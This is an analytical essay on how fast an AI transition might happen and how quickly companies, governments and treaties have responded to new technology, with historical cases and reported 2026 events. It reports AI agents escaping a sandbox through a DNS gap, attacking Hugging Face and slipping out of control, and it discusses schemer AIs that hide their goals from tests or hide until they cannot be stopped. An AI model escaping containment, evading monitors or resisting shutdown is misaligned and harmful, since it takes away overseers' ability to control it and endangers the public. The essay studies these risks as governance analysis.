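In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared transitions lasting decades, months and hours. If the transition took decades, governments could pass laws and researchers could test their ideas on real systems. If it took hours, people could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand.

What Christiano calls a slow transition would still be very fast. In a 2018 essay, he defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than 20 years. He expected AI below human level to transform the world first, so people would have plenty of experience with weaker systems before they faced a superintelligence.

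According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in a slow transition people could test AI slightly less capable than themselves and win governments over, and they would not have to get everything right in advance. The drawback is that ordinary political and economic competition would decide the outcome, with "no real locus of control".

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car. A driver going 30 metres a second who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before touching the brakes, and better brakes would not shorten that distance. Similarly, a government may have the power to stop a dangerous project but need months to learn about it and agree on what to do.

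Fast change is harder to handle because technology can speed up tenfold, while people cannot think ten times faster and elections still come every few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier than the one they made.

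Speed also makes it harder to align AI, meaning to give it the goals its developers intend. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said a few months would probably not be enough. Tests might not expose an AI that hid its goals, like Cotra's Schemers, and developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to redesign and retrain a system. Kokotajlo was not sure that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research.

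These are good reasons to want more time, but a slower transition might require AI that is worse in other ways. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider AI modelled on the brain, which would be hard to understand and therefore hard to control if it improved quickly. But that difficulty might also keep it from redesigning itself quickly, which would make a fast transition less likely. They suggest that safety researchers who opposed brain-like AI because it was hard to understand may have paid too little attention to its effect on the speed of the transition.

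### A possible argument for speed

A fast transition would begin while people still ran governments, armies and companies, because they would have had little time to hand these over to AI. A sudden change would also be hard to ignore. If AI went from writing software to running most of a country's factories within a year, voters would know about it, and the government could still send the police to the data centres.

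One possible argument is that a fast transition gives people a better chance to prevent disaster, though nobody prominent seems to defend it in full. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum essay, comes close. It suggests that people may be more likely to halt a danger that arrives suddenly and is easy to identify. In a slow transition, AI would make the world very strange long before it could cause human extinction, so the real danger might not stand out. The essay still concludes that a slow transition is more likely to end well.

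The argument is right that gradual change can be hard to notice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point, but proposes a remedy that doesn't require a fast transition. Governments could agree in advance to treat a specific trigger, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers, as the start of the emergency.

A fast transition might also be less visible than the argument assumes, because the earliest and fastest changes would probably happen inside AI companies. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but voters and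 most officials still cannot judge the evidence for themselves.

People would also lose some means of influence early. Machine learning researchers could refuse to work for a reckless company today, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they organise to do so. But their refusal would have little effect once AI could do their jobs, even if the law and the army had not changed.

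### Losing control without a takeover

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, thinks people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it to. He wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, and explained the argument to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025.

Duvenaud believes Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If AI could do the work and the fighting more cheaply, a government would no longer need its citizens for either. Citizens could still protest, but if 30 or 40 percent of them had nothing else to do, the government might restrict protest to keep the country running.

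People could lose their influence over the outcome without anyone planning it. Politicians who relied on AI advisers would do their jobs better, so voters would prefer them. Every party might promise to protect jobs, but no government could slow automation without falling behind other countries. People could also lose influence over culture as AI systems communicated more with one another.

Wiblin objected that people would own the AI, so the profits would make them richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but gained little of the new wealth. Kings also began with nearly everything and ended up as figureheads. He fears that human owners would be in a similar position in a machine economy they neither ran nor understood, and that the people or systems in charge might stop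 respecting the owners' property.

The aristocracy is a useful comparison because it declined slowly. Landowners dominated Parliament in 1815 and used it to keep out cheap foreign grain. They lost that protection in 1846, and the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws in 1911. Landowners had a century of warning and a great deal of political power, but they still lost their position. However, some did well out of industry, as the Duke of Bridgewater did from coal and canals. And those who lost their estates could still take a job, which people might not be able to do in Duvenaud's scenario.

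Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument that people would lose everything. He expects life to be comfortable at first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, until people have to compete with machines for land or energy.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* reaches a similar conclusion about a transition that goes fairly well. Its author guesses that, without extremely robust safeguards, most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years after the transition, though some might have uploaded their minds instead of dying.

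None of this makes a fast transition safer than a slow one. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose some power, and then either alignment fails or a much faster takeover follows. He wants governments to get better at forecasting, coordinating and making decisions before people lose their influence, and a fast transition would give governments less time to do that.

### Institutions as brakes

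Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better AI would transform society so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, rather than to a separate species with plans of its own.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

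If they are right, the chance to shape the outcome won't begin and end at the same time for everyone. Hospitals, banks and schools would each adopt AI at their own pace and could learn from one another's mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. They want society to become more resilient, so that it can withstand harm from AI that alignment fails to prevent.

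They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They see a growing gap between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

But institutions slow AI down only when its use requires their permission, as when a regulator must approve a new drug before it reaches patients. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need a hospital board or a legislature to adopt them. In such cases slow institutions are a disadvantage, because the attack happens at once and new rules take years. An AI company can also use its own systems for research as soon as they work, even if the rest of the economy takes decades to use them well.

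### A worked illustration

An illustration with invented numbers shows how time and levers could pull in opposite directions. Suppose that AI's capability doubles four times between a clear warning and the point of no return, that people need three years to respond, and that their levers halve every ten years. If one doubling takes $T$ years, the response window $W$ and the share of levers left at its end, $L$, are

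$$W=4T,\qquad L=2^{-W/10}$$

| Time per doubling | Window | Levers left at the end | Levers left if people start at once and finish in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 year | 93% | Too late |
| 1 year | 4 years | 76% | 81% |
| 5 years | 20 years | 25% | 81% |

If each doubling takes three months, people keep nearly all their means of shaping the outcome but have no time to use them. They have plenty of time at five years per doubling, but only a quarter of those means remain at the end. One year per doubling looks like a good compromise, but the best pace seems to be nine months, which gives people exactly the three years they need.

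That result depends on when people act. If they start as soon as they get the warning, they finish with 81 percent of their levers at either of the slower speeds. The slowest transition also leaves 17 more years to correct mistakes.

People might take longer to recognise a slow danger. If they start acting only after two of the four doublings, they would finish a year too late at one year per doubling. At five years per doubling, they would start in year 10 and finish in year 13 with 41 percent of their levers, which might be enough. So even with this delay, a faster transition would be better only if 41 percent is too little and the speed would have made people act sooner.

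The other important assumption is that people lose levers as time passes, regardless of what AI can do. Suppose instead that they lose levers only as AI improves, and that 76 percent are left after four doublings, however long each doubling takes. A prompt response would then leave people with 81 percent of their levers if each doubling takes one year and 96 percent if it takes five. A slower transition would always be at least as good as a faster one.

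Duvenaud's argument fits this second version better, since governments would stop needing people only once AI could replace them. But people would go on handing work to AI even if it stopped improving. Kokotajlo's team thinks AI frozen at its present level would still change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. A realistic model would therefore include both kinds of loss. A slow transition is most dangerous if the loss comes mainly from habit, as when a ministry stops training staff to do the work its software does.

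The illustration also holds the response time at three years and the point of no return at four doublings. Societies have taken anything from weeks to decades to respond to new technology. The resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend could delay the point of no return, for example if power stations could run safely without AI. A successful attack on those power stations could bring it closer.

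### How fast AI research is moving

AI companies now measure how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to release a system.

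In November, OpenAI published figures on the tasks that its researchers give to agents, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports alongside measurements of Anthropic:

| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October | Researchers may have learned which tasks to give them |
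| Tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | The same |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Claude supplied some of the ratings |
| Anthropic's rate of progress, as METR estimates it | 1.9 times the historical rate | METR could not run a controlled experiment |

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". When the company asked them about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team in exchange for three months of access to the best agents.

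METR's estimate of the acceleration has attracted the most attention. METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

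An overall rate of progress twice as fast implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power is fixed,

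$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress}\propto\sqrt{\text{research labour}}$$

so the labour has to increase by a factor of between $2^2=4$ and $3^2=9$. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra raises this to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. Cotra compares this to researchers who experience ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration, set at roughly twice the fastest rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. An agreed threshold therefore doesn't give a clear warning by itself, because people can disagree about whether the company has reached it.

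Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's report that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Progress is 90 percent faster than before, and 80 percent of that increase, or 72 percent, is due to AI. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 percent.

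The methods Lifland and colleagues use mostly point to dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even Kokotajlo's version of the main model had put the probability of the acceleration METR seems to have found below 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues adjusted the forecast by keeping only the model runs that matched the new estimate. That is a reasonable first step, but as they acknowledge, a model that gave the acceleration such a low probability may be wrong in other ways.

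Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is much less capable in real work than standard tests suggest. Extrapolating from those tests, he calculated that the best AI in September should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. His estimates from the companies' internal data put the task length for the same success rate at about 12 minutes for agents at OpenAI and 9 minutes for those at Google. The test-based figure is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

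Both sides could be right. A researcher who runs several agents at once can get much more done even if half of them fail, as long as she can tell which ones failed. Naam's figures also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic. He considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead, and calls on it to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement until it does.

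In the illustration, whether people have time to respond would depend on how much progress accelerates. If capability had been doubling every year, the window would have been four years. A response that takes three years would come too late if progress were 1.9 times as fast, which would shorten the window to 2.1 years, and just too late at 1.4 times, which would leave about 2.9. At 1.1 times, the window would be 3.6 years, which is enough. All three speeds are within METR's range of estimates.

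### Buying time

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In the plan that Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China would ban runaway acceleration, check each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. His team gives this or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

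A pause can also make the next race faster. If companies kept building data centres during the pause and the agreement then collapsed, they might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power to race with. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. A government seems unlikely to destroy such valuable buildings just as its rival starts to race, unless each country's inspectors could make sure that the other did the same.

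Even this slow path would take away one of the sources of influence that Duvenaud thinks matter most. By the mid-2030s in Kokotajlo's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a dividend from the AI economy. The plan tries to protect them by spreading AI among many companies and countries and making AI research public. Those measures may work, but the extra years would not be enough without them.

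Another proposal is to start the transition earlier to make it last longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that finding better algorithms now would leave fewer that AI could find all at once later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that today's few leading companies may be better at coordinating than whoever replaced them. It accepts that a late and slow transition would be safer still in the abstract. The proposal made more sense when automated research seemed distant. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is hardly any time left to start early.

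### What people must settle before AI can help

People will have AI to help them respond, so some problems can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which is less worthwhile if AI will soon search much faster. Nanotechnology can mostly wait too, because it will probably arrive late, when better AI advice is available. People could also agree to postpone some decisions, for example by not sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System until they have worked out how to govern what the probes find.

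AI may also help with alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. But people would first need AI researchers they could trust, and building those is part of the alignment problem.

Advice is easiest to use when people can check it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, then withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Nobody could find an error in advice about a peace treaty that quickly, and the parties might not agree that it was one.

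AI also can't speed up every part of a decision. Suppose two of the three years in the illustration go to research and drafting, and one to negotiations and votes. If AI did the research and drafting ten times faster, the response would still take 1.2 years, longer than the one-year window. To respond in time, people would have to start negotiating before the warning or agree beforehand on a faster procedure.

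Some problems will arise before AI is good enough to solve them. A president or chief executive could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and a later superintelligence would then take orders from that person. Only rules already in force could prevent this. Who holds office during the transition also depends on elections and appointments from years earlier.

Governments may not be able to use AI's help even when it exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observed in 2025 that British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models, although the public could. Changing the purchasing rules and training staff would require little scientific progress, but could save months during a fast transition.

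Agreements between rivals have the earliest deadline. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future's resources to a one in five chance of having everything. Once one country was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to share. The two governments would have to make a deal while forecasts were still uncertain, when the public would find it hardest to see the need for one.

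## How quickly societies have responded to new technology

The illustration of the response window assumed that people need three years to respond to a warning. The cases below show how long societies have taken in the past. For each case, the time runs from a warning that informed people could recognise to the first binding response, meaning an enforceable law, treaty or order.

| Case | Warning | First binding response | Time between | Did it work? |
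|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | American warships arrive, 1853 | The government lifts its ban on building large ships, 1853 | Months | Not for that government, which fell in 1868, but its successor kept Japan independent |
| Qing China | Britain wins the First Opium War, 1842 | A programme of arsenals and shipyards, from 1861 | 19 years | No. Japan defeated China in 1895 and the dynasty fell in 1912 |
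| Ethiopia | Britain defeats Emperor Tewodros, 1868 | Emperor Menelik calls up an army with modern rifles, 1895 | 27 years | Yes, for almost 40 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | A ban on most nuclear tests, 1963; the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 18 and 23 years | Partly. Nine countries now have the weapons |
| Ozone layer | Chemists warn about CFCs, 1974 | A US ban on most CFC aerosols, 1978; the Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 4 and 13 years | Yes. The ozone layer is recovering |

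These cases are famous because the danger turned out to be real, and hindsight makes it easy to pick the warning that mattered. The king of the Netherlands wrote to the Japanese government in 1844, urging it to open the country before someone forced it to. If we count from his letter, Japan took nine years to respond instead of a few months.

Choosing other cases would also make the record look worse. Egypt was building European-style factories and sending students to Paris decades before Japan did. It borrowed heavily to modernise, went bankrupt in 1876, and came under British occupation in 1882. So the table shows what a response involved and how long it took, but not how often societies respond in time.

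### Societies that faced better-armed outsiders

Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into what is now Tokyo Bay in July 1853 with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name, had no navy that could stop him. The shogun's government signed a treaty with Perry the next year. A worse treaty in 1858 exempted Americans from Japanese courts and took away Japan's control over its tariffs.

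The government also lifted its ban on large ships within months, and in 1855 it opened a naval school with Dutch instructors. But Japan consisted of more than 250 domains, many with their own soldiers, and two of the strongest, Satsuma and Chōshū, turned against the shogun. After fighting Western warships in the 1860s and losing, both domains bought rifles and steamships from British merchants, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogun.

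The new leaders abolished the domains in 1871. Two years later they introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's special position as warriors, although most of the leaders were samurai themselves. They hired foreign experts but replaced them as soon as they could. British engineers built Japan's first railway, which opened in 1872, and by 1880 Japanese engineers had dug a railway tunnel through a mountain without them. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its separate courts in Japan, and the next year Japan defeated China. Japan responded to Perry within months but took about 40 years to catch up.

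China was warned first, when it lost the Opium War to Britain in 1842. The scholar Wei Yuan soon published a book that urged the Chinese to resist the foreigners by learning their techniques. Japanese reformers read it eagerly, but the court in Beijing did little. From 1850 the court was also fighting the Taiping rebellion, a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people. It started a serious programme of modernisation only after British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860.

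By the late 1880s the programme had given China two German-built battleships that were more powerful than any ship in the Japanese navy. But regional officials controlled the fleets and didn't always help one another. The northern fleet stayed away when France destroyed the squadron at Fuzhou in 1884, and it fought Japan almost alone ten years later. The court also kept the old system for choosing officials until 1905, so ambitious young men went on studying the Confucian classics instead of engineering.

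One Chinese purchase especially relevant to AI was a squadron of steamships with British crews, which the court ordered from Britain in the early 1860s. When the ships arrived in 1863, their commander, Sherard Osborn, would obey only the emperor, and only if the orders came through the British official who had arranged the sale. The Chinese government sent the squadron away because it did not want a navy it couldn't command. It could refuse the ships because it was already winning the civil war without them.

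Ethiopia's emperor Tewodros II wanted European weapons so badly that he made missionaries cast a giant mortar. In 1862 he wrote to Queen Victoria for help. When no answer came, he imprisoned the British consul and other Europeans, and Britain sent an army of about 13,000. The army defeated his forces in April 1868, and he shot himself. Before leaving, the British gave guns to a regional ruler who had helped them. He used the guns to defeat Tewodros's successor in 1871 and became emperor the next year.

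Menelik II, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, had been buying rifles for years. He signed a treaty with Italy that brought him a loan and more weapons. The Italian text made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, but the Amharic text did not. He renounced the treaty in 1893, and when Italian troops advanced in 1895, he called up his army. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with rifles, faced fewer than 18,000 soldiers on the Italian side. The Ethiopians killed, wounded or captured more than half of them. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

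China, Japan and Ethiopia could all buy modern weapons, so a lack of access doesn't explain why China failed. But Japan and Ethiopia could hardly have succeeded without these weapons, and they could get them because outsiders competed with one another. In Japan, French officers trained the shogun's soldiers while a Scottish merchant supplied his enemies. Italy helped to arm the Ethiopian emperor who later defeated it.

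Unified command seems to have mattered more. By the time of their decisive wars, Japan and Ethiopia each had leaders who could send most of the country's forces against one enemy, while China's fleets answered to different officials. Learning to make the technology mattered in the longer run. Ethiopia kept buying its weapons abroad, and when Italy attacked again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, the Italians took the capital in seven months. Japan was also lucky that the American Civil War distracted the United States for four of the years when Japan was weakest.

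A country that falls behind in AI can follow Japan's example by buying chips, copying published methods and training its own engineers. But humanity as a whole could not catch up in this way with an AI that had turned against it. People would have to rely on another AI and be sure that it would take their orders, unlike Osborn, who refused to take orders from Chinese provincial officials.

### Dangers that rivals shared

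The United States tried to put the atomic bomb under international control less than a year after using it. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every stage of producing material for bombs. The authority would be able to send inspectors into any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would destroy its own bombs, but only once the system was working.

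The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bombs first and inspections later. The American plan would have required it to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States was still armed, while the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviet Union was building. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

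Congress moved much faster because it didn't need any foreign government's consent. President Truman signed the law that put American atomic research under a civilian commission on 1 August 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, rival governments had made almost no binding agreements about nuclear weapons apart from a 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Eight months after the crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. Two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The near miss had made agreement urgent, but the three governments could also build on negotiations about tests that they had begun in 1958.

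The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them, though they promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to acquire bombs and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and only nine have it today, so the treaty probably helped. But it did not stop the arms race, and by 1986 the Soviet Union and the United States had more than 60,000 warheads between them. They never used them on each other, but that is due at least as much to deterrence and luck as to any treaty.

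Ozone depletion was an easier problem. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science, but many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978.

An international agreement took nine more years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had proved that CFCs caused the hole. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to make money from substitutes. It preferred an international rule to an American one because an international rule would also bind its foreign competitors. The protocol also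 restricted trade with countries that refused to join.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak. It required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, so governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 into a complete ban. They had time to do this because the damage built up over decades. A UN-backed scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone over Antarctica would recover to its 1980 level in about 2066. If AI left people only a year or two to act, they might not have time to strengthen a first treaty as weak as this one.

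### Companies and AI in 2026

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents was training on a search task in a system that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in DNS, the service that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

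One reason may be that the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under a rule OpenAI had already published in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. If the rule covered this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

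OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to the internet during the pause. It has since introduced Control Room, a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too.

Thirty-five seconds is about 250 times faster than two and a half hours, but the count starts only when someone gives the order, after people have noticed the problem and decided what to do. Control Room also can't reach a model running on somebody else's computers.

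None of the historical cases involved this difficulty, because the technology could not act to resist control. People smuggled CFCs after the ban, but the gases could not evade it on their own. The September agent did get around a barrier, apparently just to get help with its task. An AI that wanted to avoid being stopped would have a reason to hide until it could no longer be stopped. The times in the table may therefore be too optimistic for AI, even if people now respond no more slowly than before.

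The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after the July attack on Hugging Face were not enough. But OpenAI reacted faster in September than in July, when it began treating the problem as a security incident on the 5th and most of the agents that joined the attack kept running until the 12th.

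Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after its own incidents, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of four AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", because each company currently decides for itself when to slow down and resume.

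A company that acts alone also bears extra costs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and a rival that skipped the checks could spend that money on improving its models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, describes OpenAI's proposal for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal does not specify the first limit or the requirements for passing it. It has the same attraction that the Montreal Protocol had for DuPont, but it also has the problem that defeated Baruch's plan, since no company will want to stop before it can check that the others have stopped.

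### Courts, legislatures and treaties

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The lawsuit came about four months after the July attack. Bonta could move quickly because he relied on existing laws, including an 1872 definition of public nuisance. But the lawsuit doesn't bind OpenAI unless a court rules against it or the two sides settle.

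California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted every known incident as one violation by each defendant, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $400,000, a negligible sum for the company. The court could count many more violations, for instance one for each customer OpenAI misled, but the orders would probably still matter more than the fines.

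Courts also need evidence that is in the company's hands. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

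Legislatures take longer, because they have to write new rules and win a majority for them. By 9 September 2026, the California legislature had passed two bills on independent AI assessors and auditors that members had introduced in early 2025. OpenAI supported both, along with two other bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and had changed its position because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities. He also asked Congress to pass national safety requirements before it adjourned. President Trump, however, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

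Diplomats responded surprisingly quickly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons for more than a decade before they agreed on a hotline. But the new channel doesn't limit what either country may build, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The channel is also useful only if an incident leaves the two governments enough time to contact each other.

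The slowest response has been to weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control. After 13 years of talks, 128 countries agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports, and the conference did not decide whether they would be.

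The talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block what most of the others want. Supporters of a landmine ban faced the same obstacle in the 1990s, so they began separate negotiations in October 1996. Fourteen months later, 122 countries signed a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Countries could agree on an advanced AI treaty just as fast if they went ahead without those that object, but it would leave out the countries that build the most capable systems.

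| Who acted | Response in 2026 | Time taken | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped the September job | 2.5 hours | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Added barriers and resumed training | 11 days | OpenAI, for as long as it chooses |
| United States and China | Agreed on talks and an incident channel | About 10 weeks after the July attack | Neither country's AI developers |
| California's attorney general | Sued over the July attack | About 4 months | Nobody until a ruling or settlement |
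| California's legislature | Passed two bills on AI assessors and auditors | About a year and a half | Assessors and auditors, once the bills are law |
| UN weapons conference | Agreed to start drafting rules | 13 years | Undecided |

Binding rules generally take longer when more parties have to accept them. OpenAI can stop a job on its own computers in seconds, but it has no authority over Anthropic, and California has no authority over China. Responses that would apply to every developer are therefore the least likely to arrive in time. The UN drafting is due to finish in late 2028, while the November timelines update forecasts that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027.

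The test ban shows that early negotiation can shorten the wait for a treaty. Negotiators signed it within ten months of the missile crisis, having spent the four years before the crisis arguing over inspections and deciding which kinds of test a treaty could cover. Governments could do the same work on AI now, such as working out how inspectors would check a data centre and what would count as a violation, even if they aren't yet willing to sign anything.
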